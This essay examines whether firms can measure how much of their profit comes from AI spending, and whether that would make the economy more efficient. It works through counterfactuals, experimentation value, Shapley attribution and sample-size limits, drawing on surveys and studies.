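# Can firms trace AI spending to profit, and would doing so make the economy more efficient?

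## What it means to credit a gain to AI

Businesses buy artificial intelligence (AI), such as chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out multi-step tasks, because they expect it to raise their profits. It is hard to establish whether it has done so. Attribution means working out how much of a change in profit, cost or output AI caused.

An imaginary accounting firm has 100 staff, $20 million in revenue and $2 million in profit. In January it buys AI tools at $40 per employee per month, or $48,000 a year. Staff soon say they work faster, and profit for the year is $2.06 million, up 3%. But in the same year the firm raised its fees, a local rival closed and two experienced managers left, so nobody at the firm can say how much of the extra $60,000 came from the AI.

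To say so, they would need a number that appears in no ledger, namely the profit that the same firm would have made over the same period without the AI. This is the counterfactual, and attribution is a subtraction:

effect of AI on profit = profit with AI − profit the same firm would have made without it

The firm observes only its profit with AI. If it would have earned $1.9 million without the tools, they added $160,000, far more than the visible rise. If it would have earned $2.1 million without them because of the rival's closure, the tools reduced its profit by $40,000, even though profit grew that year. Last year's profit is a poor estimate of what the firm would have earned without AI because so much else changed. Survey opinions don't provide that estimate either. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that when 37% of respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey credited AI with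 some positive effect on earnings, they were not estimating what earnings would have been without it.

In late 2024, the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 three-month licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, about 70% of them to volunteers. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most users saved time, but the evaluators found no evidence that this had improved productivity. The department said its evaluation had no counterfactual, so the result is weak evidence in either direction.

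On 13 November 2026 Gartner, a technology research firm, forecast worldwide AI spending of $4 trillion in 2027, up 47.5% on 2026, which implies about $2.7 trillion for 2026. Infrastructure such as servers makes up 59% of the 2027 figure. In May, Gartner (2026) said the main spenders so far were technology companies and the biggest cloud providers, rather than ordinary enterprises.

Ordinary firms spend much less, and the amounts vary widely. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracks the US business customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, firms in the top tenth spent $801, and the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. At the median rate, the accounting firm would spend about $20,000 a year, and its partners might reasonably never evaluate the expense. At $801 per employee per month, it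 would spend about $960,000 a year, nearly half of its profit, and the partners could hardly avoid evaluating it. However, Ramp's customers are not representative of US businesses. About 57% of them paid for AI in October, whereas a nationally representative Census Bureau survey that Benaich cites found that 19.8% of firms used it in a two-week period ending in early May.

### From a saved hour to profit

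When staff say they work faster, they are describing time saved on tasks, which doesn't by itself raise profit. The saved time has to lead to more or better output, that output has to increase sales or lower the firm's costs, and the firm has to keep the gain. Suppose each of the firm's 100 employees saves an hour a week for 48 weeks. At $50 an hour, the 4,800 hours saved are worth $240,000, five times the price of the tools. How much of that becomes profit depends on what the firm and its employees do with the saved time.

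The time an AI tool appears to save may never have been freed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the saving. The "stopwatch view" subtracts the time a task takes with the tool from the time it takes without it. The "ledger view" compares two whole workflows, each run until someone uses the result. On the ledger view, some of the saved time has only moved, for instance from the person who writes a document to the person who has to check it. Lijo's "breakeven defect cost" is the cost per undetected error at which the tool no longer saves money. If an accountant drafts each tax return half an hour faster, saving $25, but lets through one more error in every 100 returns, the breakeven is $25 ÷ 0.01, or $2,500 per error. Correcting a typing mistake costs less than that, but a client's tax penalty could cost much more.

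The saved hour may also turn into slack. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) in the previous week reported an average cut in working time of 3.8%. The time workers saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. I would not rely on the exact figure.

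Workers estimated both numbers themselves, rating their current output against a pre-AI baseline of 100, and such rough guesses would make any true correlation look weaker than it is. Still, if the accountants use the hour for longer lunch breaks, payroll doesn't change and the $240,000 never appears in the accounts.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024, and 85% of the chatbot users said they put the saved time into other job tasks. Whether that helps the employer depends on the task. Some of the new work, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for AI use, exists only because of the AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the answers to official pay records and found no effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, ruling out average effects above 2%. The gain had therefore not gone into higher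 pay. They could not test whether it had gone into profit, because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

They compare the Danish pattern to the low point of a productivity J-curve. In such a curve, measured productivity stalls or falls while firms build assets that their books do not record, such as training and reorganised work, and then rises later. If they are right, the accounting firm's answer will depend on the year in which it measures the gain.

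Output can also rise because people work more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company under a "2x mandate", compares software developers with themselves before and after they adopted AI. At the level of use they had reached by April 2026, their monthly count of pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) was up by roughly three-quarters. Extra working days accounted for at most about a fifth of that rise, because every added pull request leaves a timestamp that can make a day look active. But the time between a developer's first and last recorded actions also grew by about 40 minutes a day. If those developers draw a fixed salary, the extra time costs the company nothing and makes its profit look better, while output per hour rises by less than the count of pull requests suggests.

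Suppose the accountants do use the hour to prepare more tax returns. The firm gains only if clients want them. Without new clients, the firm has spare capacity, which saves money if it lets the firm skip a hire or cancel an outside contract. Otherwise, the firm keeps paying for that capacity. Cancelled contracts are the easiest saving to see. Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes companies that paid for their growing AI use by cutting software licences and outside services such as copywriting.

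Even if AI lowers a firm's costs, the firm may not keep the savings. If rival accountants buy the same tools, clients will press for lower fees, and a 1.2% cut on revenue of $20 million would take $240,000, the entire value of the saved hours. A 2.5% pay rise on a payroll of $9.6 million would have the same effect. Falling fees also make it harder to estimate what profit would have been without AI. If rivals would have cut their fees whether or not this firm bought the tools, its profit would have fallen without them, so the tools added to profit even in a year when it stayed flat.

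Perfect data would not fully solve this problem, because AI and a redesigned workflow are often complements, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. Suppose the AI tools alone would add $20,000 to profit, the new workflow alone would add $20,000, and the two together add $150,000. Removing either one would reduce the gain by $130,000. Crediting each with that amount gives a total of $260,000, more than the firm gained. The firm can therefore calculate what it would lose without AI, but there is no definite "AI's share" of the $150,000. The Danish survey is weak evidence that such cases are common. Reported benefits were highest at workplaces that combined encouragement, company chatbots and training, where 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, though workplaces that train their staff may also differ in other ways.

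Because profit is so far removed from the task, many firms track a proxy metric, an easily counted stand-in for value. Examples are active licences, hours that staff say they save, and tokens, the small units of text in which providers meter and usually bill AI use. According to the article in the Oman Observer, executives first encouraged as much use as possible, then began to economise after spending millions of dollars. Tokens measure how much AI a firm uses, so executives could do both without knowing what that use had earned.

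### Profit and overall efficiency

Profit is one firm's revenue minus its costs. Overall efficiency is how much the whole economy produces from its resources. Two productivity measures fall between them, and people often use these as if they measured one or the other.

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Analysts often approximate it by revenue per worker, which is $200,000 at the accounting firm. Elisity, a cybersecurity company in the same New York Times article, uses a variant called "bionic head count". It divides AI spending by the average cost of an employee, adds the result to the number of human staff, and divides revenue by the total. At the accounting firm, where an average employee costs $96,000, the AI tools would count as half a person. The ratio is easy to compute, but it can't show whether AI caused a gain, since higher fees would raise it just as a better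 tool would. It also changes with the price of AI. Elisity pays a flat rate for 150 users and estimates that its spending would quadruple if its supplier charged by the token.

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

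If output grows by 4%, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour's share is two-thirds and capital's one-third, total factor productivity grows by about 2.3%. This figure is what remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so it includes the effects of everything nobody measured. When analysts use revenue in place of output, a firm that widens its markup (the margin of price over cost) looks more productive even if it produces no more than before.

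A firm's profit can rise without the economy becoming more efficient, or the reverse. Suppose the accounting firm uses AI to write better advertisements and takes $300,000 of business from an equally good rival. This is called business stealing, because the firm gains only what its rival loses. The town's accountants prepare the same number of tax returns as before, and the economy is slightly less efficient because of the cost of the advertising. Suppose instead that every accountant in town learns to prepare a return in half the time, and competition lowers fees to match. Profits end up where they began, but the economy is more efficient because each return takes half the labour.

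Clients may also switch because the firm does the same work with fewer hours. This is reallocation, the movement of sales, workers and capital from less productive firms to more productive ones, and it raises overall efficiency. In the winning firm's accounts, reallocation and business stealing look the same, since both show up as more clients and more profit. A firm could therefore know exactly how much of its gain came from AI and still not know whether the economy had gained.

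Some of AI's value doesn't become profit for any firm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimated the US consumer surplus from generative AI, the amount users would be willing to pay beyond what they do pay, at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Most of the tools are free or nearly free.

Whether firms learn to attribute profit to AI depends on the evidence inside companies, but the effect on the economy's efficiency depends on markets. Firms might become expert at attribution and use it to find the best way to take one another's customers, which need not make the economy more efficient. They might also fail at attribution while the economy gains anyway, because competition drives firms that use AI badly out of business even if nobody knows why they failed.

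The most hopeful view is that firms that can measure AI's effect will spend where it earns a return, outcompete other firms and raise overall efficiency as they grow. Sceptics reply that too much changes at once in a large organisation for anyone to isolate AI's contribution. Others think that firms can profit from AI without measuring its effect, and that trying to measure it may mislead them into pursuing whatever is easiest to count.

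## The case that firms able to measure AI will outcompete the rest

The hopeful view is a chain of five premises:

1. AI projects differ widely in what they return for their cost.
2. A firm that can tell the good projects from the bad moves its money to the good ones.
3. Its costs then fall, or its products improve.
4. It gains market share.
5. Its rivals copy it or shrink.

A firm with good enough records could check the premises about returns, budgets and costs, since these describe what happens inside the firm. It can't settle the premises about market share and rivals from its internal data, because those depend on how easily customers can switch, whether the firm can grow to serve them and how quickly competitors learn.

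### What it is worth to know which projects work

Suppose a firm runs ten AI projects that cost $1 million each. Two return $4 million each, three return $1 million each, and five return nothing.

| What the firm funds | Cost | Return | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten projects | $10m | $11m | $1m |
| Only the five that return something | $5m | $11m | $6m |
| Five projects, with one $4m project swapped for a useless one | $5m | $7m | $2m |

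Knowing which five projects to drop is worth up to $5 million, less the cost of measuring. Dropping one of the $4 million projects and keeping a useless one instead reduces that gain by $4 million. If the firm makes this mistake with both $4 million projects, it loses $2 million and would have done better to fund everything. Dropping a good project forgoes a net $3 million, while keeping a useless one wastes only $1 million, so a firm with a rough measure should be slow to cut.

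Measuring each project's return is valuable only because the returns differ. If each of the ten projects returned $1.1 million, the firm would still net $1 million, but knowing the individual returns would be worth nothing because the firm would have no losing project to drop.

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, make this relationship exact. They report that the effects of ideas tested at Netflix cluster around zero with a wide spread, and they derive what it is worth to test an idea before adopting it. In the simplest case, the ideas' net returns follow a bell curve that averages zero and the firm adopts only those that test positive. Their formula then reduces to:

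value of testing one idea ≈ 0.4 × spread² ÷ √(spread² + error²)

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of the ideas' true returns and "error" is the standard error of the test. With a spread of $1 million, a perfect test is worth about $400,000 per idea. A test with an error of $1 million is worth about $280,000, and one with an error of $3 million is worth about $130,000. So even a poor measure has some value, as long as its errors are random and don't systematically favour bad projects.

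There is decent evidence that returns to AI vary this much, at least within one company. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on seven uses of generative AI at a large cross-border online retailer. (One author worked for the retailer and two consulted for it.) A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3%. Better search and AI-written product descriptions typically added 2–3%, and some advertising uses had no detectable effect. Part of the difference was that the chatbot gave shoppers live help they would not otherwise have had before buying, whereas in most of the other uses the AI was competing with human work. Returns varied this widely even though the retailer's managers had picked all seven uses because they looked promising.

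Outside AI, the gap between the best ideas and the average one can be even wider. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. An A/B test randomly shows users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. The average idea changed the share of successful searches by 0.001%, while the best raised it by about 1.5%, and Bing's staff valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars. A later version of the paper, quoted by marketingbs in *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8% of the historical gains to the top 2% of ideas. Bing's engineers also found it very hard to predict which ideas would work, which is the best reason to measure. But these were small changes to a mature product, each tested on about 20 million users, and an ordinary firm choosing between ten AI projects has far less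 data.

### How the advantage could grow

Advocates often add that the advantage compounds, because what a firm learns in one round of spending improves the next. The ten-project firm can illustrate this, assuming it spends $10 million every year, a project that returns $4 million once does so every year, and new ideas are as good on average as the old ones.

In the first year the firm nets $1 million. It then keeps its two winners and spends the other $8 million on new ideas, a fifth of which should also be winners. Its expected net gain is $6.8 million in the second year, $11.4 million in the third and $15.2 million in the fourth. A firm that can't tell which of its projects are winners keeps netting about $1 million a year.

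The gap grows quickly, but each year's improvement is a fifth smaller than the last because fewer places remain to fill with winners. The gain can't exceed $30 million, which would require all ten projects to be winners. Gains would compound only if the firm put them into a larger programme or became better at choosing new ideas. The assumption that winners keep returning $4 million is also generous, since rivals may adopt the same tools and force prices down.

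Gardea, a software engineer who works on growth and experimentation at the grocery delivery company Instacart, argues in the June 2026 essay *AI Has a Measurement Problem* that without measurement "every adoption decision is driven by what peers are doing". Boards see other companies adopting AI and press their managers to show adoption, and the managers turn that pressure into spending targets.

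A survey of chief executives reported by APMdigest gives this some support. In it, 64% said the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value, yet 68% said their organisation had clear metrics for the return on innovation. Either those metrics are less useful than they sound, or executives disregard them for fear of falling behind.

Imitation would do little harm if firms could see one another's results. A rival that knew which two projects returned $4 million each could copy only those, spend $2 million and net $6 million, as much as the firm that did the measuring. But rivals can usually see only that a competitor has bought AI tools and announced ten projects, and a rival that copies all ten also copies the five useless ones.

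### Who makes the argument, and what they sell

Eric Glyman, co-founder and chief executive of the corporate spending company Ramp, argued in a blog post of 4 June 2026, *Ramp at $44 Billion: The Third Pillar*, that the problem with companies' AI budgets is "blind spending" rather than spending itself. In his example, a finance chief whose AI bill has tripled sees a single charge from the provider and cannot tell which part of it was worthwhile. Finance wants to halve the budget and engineering wants to double it. Without attribution, neither can show that it is right, and the company has no sound basis for allocating the money.

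Glyman's evidence is that the quarter of Ramp's customers who spend most on AI have doubled their revenue since 2023, while revenue in the bottom quarter stayed flat. This comparison ranks firms by how much they spend, not how well they measure the results. Growing firms can also afford more AI, so the growth may have caused the spending. And if most firms don't know what their AI spending achieves, as Glyman says, the top quarter presumably includes many such firms whose revenue doubled anyway.

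Ramp sells software that breaks down a company's AI spending by team, user and project. In *AI spend moves fast. Know where your next AI dollar is going*, Surana reports that the software found potential savings worth 12% of the average customer's monthly AI bill. Some come from moving routine work to cheaper models, others from prompt caching, which avoids paying full price to process the same text repeatedly. One customer, AngelList, found that it had been losing $10,000 a month by not using caching.

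A firm can make savings of this kind without knowing what its AI earns. Even if the ten-project firm spent its entire $10 million on tokens, a 12% saving would be $1.2 million, while knowing which projects to drop could save up to $5 million. Tracking costs is much easier than measuring earnings, though, and most firms may start there.

Gardea deals with the harder half, connecting the cost to a result. Gardea proposes linking every AI session to a ticket, the record that software teams keep for each piece of work, so that the company can compare the session's cost with what the work achieved. How well the company can measure that achievement depends on the work. It can test a new product feature with an experiment. For a gradual migration to a new system, it can compare results before and after, which is weaker evidence. It can't test a security fix by withholding it from half its users,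 and an internal tool benefits the company only through other people's work. Gardea would label such work as a matter for judgement instead of inventing a number for it.

Gardea argues that teams that do this will "compound an edge" because they cut what fails and expand what works, while others swing between overspending and overcutting. Gardea concedes that close evaluation may discourage the unstructured exploration that produces the best ideas. Gardea has built a tool that makes these links and may release it as open source, so Gardea has less commercial interest in the claim than the other advocates do. But the essay has no data on whether companies that adopt the method do better.

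Sellers of measurement software make the same prediction with fewer reservations. Casanova (2026), in *Why most companies cannot measure their AI*, writes that companies that learn to measure what AI newly enables them to do "will compound their advantage over time". Casanova runs Olakai, which sells AI analytics, and one of its investors published the essay. The essay's most useful point is that companies that ask about a tool's return six months after rolling it out have usually recorded no baseline to compare against. Larridin, another vendor, says that customers who measure continuously know which tools work before the contracts come up for renewal.

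Some technology companies ranked their engineers by tokens used. Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, says companies should instead "rank people by how much output they're actually producing", Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*. Wu said AI is expensive but clearly worth it if engineers can ship three times as much. Cognition sells Devin, an AI agent that writes software, so it benefits if customers judge AI by the volume of software they ship. Wu was speaking on a podcast whose sponsors include Ramp, according to Metacast's *Scott Wu, Cognition*.

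Output is more closely tied to profit than tokens are, but more output doesn't by itself raise profit. Ranking people is also different from ranking AI projects. The best engineers may top the list with or without Devin, so the company would learn who is productive but not what the tool added.

McKinsey, which sells consulting, offers the fullest procedure. McKinsey's *From promise to impact* asserts that "AI impact is fully measurable" if companies treat AI like any other capital investment. It proposes five layers of measurement, each with a named owner:

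- whether the system works reliably and at a tolerable cost
- whether employees use and trust it
- whether the work becomes faster or better
- whether the business unit meets its goals, such as keeping more customers
- whether revenue, costs or margins improve

A project starts as a pilot, moves to limited live use and then expands in two stages. It must show progress at each gate between stages to get more money. These gates matter most because they tie measurement to the budget. During the pilot, the company decides how it will determine whether the project caused any effect, for example with an A/B test or a staggered rollout. The financial test comes late, once the rollout has broadened, so slow projects are less likely to be cancelled early. McKinsey predicts that gaps between early movers and everyone else will widen quickly, and a summary on its website describes leaders who measure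 well and scale only what works as "already pulling ahead". The article doesn't compare the results of companies that follow such a procedure with those of companies that don't.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), also a consultancy, puts more weight on how intensively firms use AI. In *The Era of Token-Based Competition Is Here. Is Your AI Strategy Ready?*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) examined token use at 107 public technology companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Median revenue growth was 16.5% in the fifth that used the most tokens and 5.1% in the fifth that used the fewest. As with Ramp's customers, this is a correlation, and fast-growing technology companies may use more tokens because they have many reasons to write more software.

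They also explain a growing lead differently, describing a "flywheel" in which workflows built around AI get better and cheaper as the underlying models improve. A firm that rebuilt its work early could benefit from this without measuring anything.

Kropp and colleagues do warn against maximising token use for its own sake, and they propose a measure called return on intelligence:

return on intelligence = value of output ÷ (cost of labour + cost of tokens)

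The ratio counts new revenue as well as savings, but it can't show what the AI contributed. A team that costs $900,000 in labour and $100,000 in tokens and produces $1.5 million of output has a ratio of 1.5. If the same people would have produced $1.45 million without AI, their ratio would have been 1.61, and the firm spent $100,000 on tokens to gain $50,000 of output. To find this out, the firm would need to estimate what the team would have produced without AI.

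### What has to hold for measurement to pay

The measures have to be accurate, and the people who report results often have reasons to prefer flattering ones. This happens even at companies with excellent data. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, studied A/B testing at Amazon, where Kessler works. When a company credits teams with the raw measured effect of their ideas, a team can do well by running many small, imprecise tests and launching whichever ones get lucky. The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for similar ideas, and to shrink it more when the test is noisier:

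score = average + [spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)] × (estimate − average)

If the average idea has no effect and the test's error is as large as the spread of true effects, then when a test measures a gain of 2%, the best estimate of the true gain is 1%.

One part of Amazon's business moved to this kind of scoring in 2024. Kessler compared five months before the change with the same five months a year later and found about 15% fewer tests, while the ratio of real differences to noise more than doubled. Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%, even though teams launched fewer than half as many features. The rules for launching changed at the same time, so the new scoring can't explain all of the improvement, but there was no similar shift in a part of Amazon that kept the old scoring.

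Most firms have far less data than Amazon for judging AI projects, and they often rely on the word of the people who run them. The temptation to report lucky results is therefore probably stronger than at Amazon. Kessler's model implies that this temptation grows as testing gets cheaper. If AI lets teams try many more ideas and the company takes raw results at face value, teams will tend to run more tests of less ambitious ideas, with each test too imprecise to trust.

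Managers also have to act on what they learn. Forrester's *AI Moves Marketing Measurement From Insights To Action* reports that companies' use of experiments to estimate the effects of their marketing rose substantially between 2025 and 2026, but 49% of consumer marketing decision-makers in 2026 said that analytics findings don't translate into action. The ten-project firm gains nothing from correctly identifying its five useless projects if it then funds all ten again.

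In a BCG survey, 94% of chief executives said they would keep investing in AI at current or higher levels even if it didn't pay off within the next year. That may be sensible if the gains arrive late, and firms could still move money between projects. But it suggests that a year of poor results would rarely lead firms to cut their total AI spending.

Finally, competition must be strong enough to reward the better firm, and the amount at stake must be large enough for customers and rivals to notice. The accounting firm described earlier pays $48,000 a year for its AI tools. If half that spending is useless, cutting it saves $24,000, or 0.12% of revenue, and no client will change accountants over a fee cut of that size. If the firm spent $960,000 a year, the threshold rate for the top tenth of Ramp's customers, cutting half would save $480,000. That is nearly a quarter of its profit, or enough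 to lower its fees by 2.4%. The argument is therefore much stronger for heavy users of AI than for the typical firm, unless measurement also helps the typical firm find good projects it would otherwise have missed.

Few firms seem able to measure the returns on their AI projects yet. Business Quarter's *AI investment outpaces measurement of returns* (2026) reports a survey by the technology consultancy Version 1 of 2,001 business leaders in the UK and Ireland, in which only 16% consistently tracked and reported the commercial outcomes of their AI projects. A scarce skill can give a firm an advantage, but only until its rivals learn it or find the same projects another way.

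Even a perfect experiment inside one firm would not settle the argument's premises about the market. When Fang and colleagues compared shoppers who had the chatbot with shoppers who didn't, both groups faced the same competing retailers. The researchers caution that the long-run effect depends partly on whether adoption across the industry offsets the gains. If every retailer installs a similar chatbot, the retailer in the study may need its own just to keep its existing customers, and its market share would not grow.

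## The case that large organisations cannot isolate AI's contribution

*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), an Axios article, describes a private dinner for human resources executives where one guest spoke of inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value it had created. Others at the dinner thought entire workflows might need a redesign before AI paid off. Brian Elliott of Charter, the consulting firm that hosted the dinner, said almost every company has seen individuals report gains while the organisation sees hardly any results.

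Sceptics argue that even excellent records would not show how much AI contributes to a large organisation's profit. Some of their reasons are practical, and a firm with enough money and data could overcome them. But if two inputs produce a gain only together, no amount of data will show how much of it belongs to each. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, an economics article, also distinguishes contributions that are costly to find from contributions that don't exist as separate amounts.

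### Gains that AI produces jointly with other inputs

In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz illustrated the problem of team production with two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. No one can tell from the total weight loaded in a day how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz argued that firms therefore measure effort instead, by having a supervisor watch for slacking and paying workers according to their effort. This works fairly well for lifting because the supervisor knows roughly how effort turns into loaded cargo. A company that counts AI tokens is also measuring an input, but it knows much less about how tokens turn into profit.

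Sending one man home would show how much the team loses without him. But if the crates are too heavy for one person, loading stops whichever man leaves, so each appears to be responsible for the whole day's work. The accounting firm's AI tools and new workflow raised the same problem.

Even a fairer formula for dividing credit may not isolate AI's contribution. Suppose a bank with 500 branches is considering AI tools that cost $5 million a year and a redesigned loan workflow that costs $3 million. The AI tools add nothing unless staff adopt the new workflow.

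| What the bank runs | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI only | $0 | $5m | −$5m |
| New workflow only | $1m | $3m | −$2m |
| Both | $9m | $8m | $1m |

If the bank adds the AI last, the gain rises from $1 million to $9 million, so the AI seems to be worth $8 million. If it adds the workflow last, the gain rises from nothing to $9 million, so the workflow seems to be worth $9 million. Those two values sum to $17 million, almost twice the $9 million the bank gained.

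The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, removes the double counting by averaging over the possible orders:

AI's share = ½ × (gain from AI alone) + ½ × (gain from both − gain from workflow alone) = ½ × 0 + ½ × (9 − 1) = $4 million

The same calculation gives the workflow ½ × 1 + ½ × 9, or $5 million, and the shares now sum to $9 million. In effect, each input's share is what it would have earned alone plus half of the remaining $8 million.

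Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, proposed this formula as an answer to Arthur Thomas, an accounting theorist. Thomas had argued that when a firm's assets interact, any division of their revenue is "incorrigible", meaning that no fact about the world could verify or refute it. Callen replied that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies three reasonable conditions:

- A project that interacts with nothing else is judged on its own revenue and costs.
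- Two projects that don't interact with each other receive the same credit together as they would separately.
- Projects with identical revenue and costs receive identical credit.

A firm that accepts these conditions gets a unique answer, but accepting them is a choice. Nothing the bank could observe would show that $4 million is right and $3 million is wrong. The answer also depends on how the bank lists its projects. If it records the new workflow as two projects, new forms and retraining, and neither is any use without the other, the three-way version of the formula cuts AI's share from $4 million to about $2.7 million, even though nothing the bank does has changed.

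How much this matters depends on how strongly the inputs interact. In Callen's example, one project's first-year depreciation charge is $178 if the project stands alone and $173 if the firm adds it last, so any sensible rule gives nearly the same result. The bank's AI contributes nothing if it stands alone and $8 million if the bank adds it last, so different rules can give very different results.

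Using the shares to decide what to keep could be an expensive mistake. A manager who saw that AI's share was $4 million and its cost $5 million might cancel it. The bank would then save $5 million but lose $8 million, turning a net gain of $1 million into a loss of $2 million. The bank could also be misled if it only checked whether removing each item would lose more money than it saved. If the AI cost $7 million and the workflow $5 million, each would pass that test, yet together they would cost $12 million and produce a gain of $9 million. The bank therefore has to compare whole rows of the table.

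The shares are more useful when a firm only needs to divide a total, such as when it splits a bonus pool or bills two departments for a shared system. Shares of $4 million and $5 million work for this because each department receives more than it would have earned alone.

Statistics from the branches wouldn't reveal a natural division either. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in a 1974 essay on heredity and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). His example was a wall built by two men. If both are bricklayers, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick makes no sense. Statisticians often instead measure how much of the variation in a result goes with variation in each cause, but the answer depends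 on how common each cause is. Suppose the bank's gains fall evenly across its branches. If a tenth of the branches have the new workflow, comparing branches with and without AI would put the AI's value at $0.8 million a year. If nine-tenths have it, the same comparison would give $7.2 million for the same software.

### Large gains on a task, small gains in the accounts

Even where AI's effect is a definite amount, it may be too small to find. One reason is that AI usually speeds up only part of a job. Elliott's example, in Peck's article, is that AI has made writing code faster without speeding up the work of deciding what to do with it. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a software feature, and AI halves it:

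fall in delivery time = 30% × 50% = 15%

Even if AI made coding instantaneous, delivery time would fall by only 30%, because the rest is spent on other work. The number of features delivered might not rise at all. If reviewers can check 20 changes a week, programmers who use AI to write 40 instead of 20 will only lengthen the queue for review. When the company later hires more reviewers and output jumps, the reviewers will appear to have caused the increase, although it also depended on AI.

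A smaller effect takes far more data to detect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, suggested that researchers memorise a rule for comparing two equal groups, one with a treatment and one without:

units needed per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The standard deviation measures how much the units differ from one another for other reasons. The rule gives a test with 80% power at the 5% level, so the test will detect a real effect of that size four times out of five and will report an effect one time in 20 when there is none. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) shows that the 16 comes from these two standards. The 5% level contributes 1.96 and the 80% power contributes 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7.

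Because the rule squares the ratio, an effect half as large needs four times as many units. If halving coding time shortens delivery by 15% and raises profit by 1%, then detecting the effect on delivery takes about 11 times as many units as detecting the effect on coding, and detecting the effect on profit takes 2,500 times as many. (This assumes the three measures vary equally in percentage terms.)

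Suppose each of the bank's branches makes a profit of about $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of 10%. The AI tools cost $10,000 per branch, or 1% of its profit.

| What the bank wants to tell apart | Difference in branch profit | Branches needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does nothing and AI that earns five times its cost | 5% | 64 |
| AI that does nothing and AI that breaks even | 1% | 1,600 |
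| AI that breaks even and AI that returns 50% | 0.5% | 6,400 |
| AI that breaks even and AI that returns 10% | 0.1% | 160,000 |

With 250 branches in each group, the bank can reliably detect an effect of about 2.5% or more, but the full $9 million gain from AI and the new workflow is 1.8% of its profit.

Advertisers have already faced this problem, despite having far more data than most firms have about AI. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms showed online adverts to some people and not to others. The experiments covered $2.8 million of spending, and most reached millions of customers. For the median campaign, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with such a result could not tell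 a 50% loss from a 50% profit.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical campaign. The adverts cost 14 cents per person. People spent $7 on average, but most bought nothing and a few bought a lot, so the standard deviation was $75. With a 50% profit margin, the campaign needed to add 35 cents of sales per person to return 25%. By Lehr's rule for sample sizes, an experiment would need about 735,000 people per group to distinguish a 25% return from no effect, and about 18 million per group to distinguish it from breaking even.

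Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to show reliably whether the adverts had any effect. Three could distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could distinguish a 10% return. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to make that last distinction.

Better statistics help only a little. Data on shoppers' past purchases removed up to 40% of the variation in sales. Lewis and Rao calculate that removing half of it would help as much as doubling the sample. Halving the variation would lower the smallest effect the bank could detect to about 1.8%. The bank would then have a four-in-five chance of confirming the combined gain from AI and the workflow, but it still couldn't tell whether that gain covered its cost. Later methods also made advertising experiments cheaper, and the one developed in *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2015) makes them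 more precise as well, but no saving of this kind comes close to a factor of 61.

Firms that skip the experiment and compare users with non-users may get a precise answer that is badly wrong. In 2008 the president of comScore, a data company, recommended comparing the purchases of people who had seen an advert with those of people who had not, and reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao point out that if this were true, adverts should cost at least ten times what they do. The comparison overstates the effect because advertisers aim at people who are already likely to buy. Branches that volunteer for AI may similarly have more ambitious managers. If those branches would have grown 3% faster anyway and AI adds 1%, a firm that relies on the comparison will credit AI with about 4%.

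Lewis and Rao argue that where information is so scarce, there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms spend. This challenges the hopeful view that competition will reward the firms that spend well. They found that otherwise similar companies in the same industry had vastly different advertising budgets. They also expected experiments to favour very large firms, because only they have enough customers to learn much.

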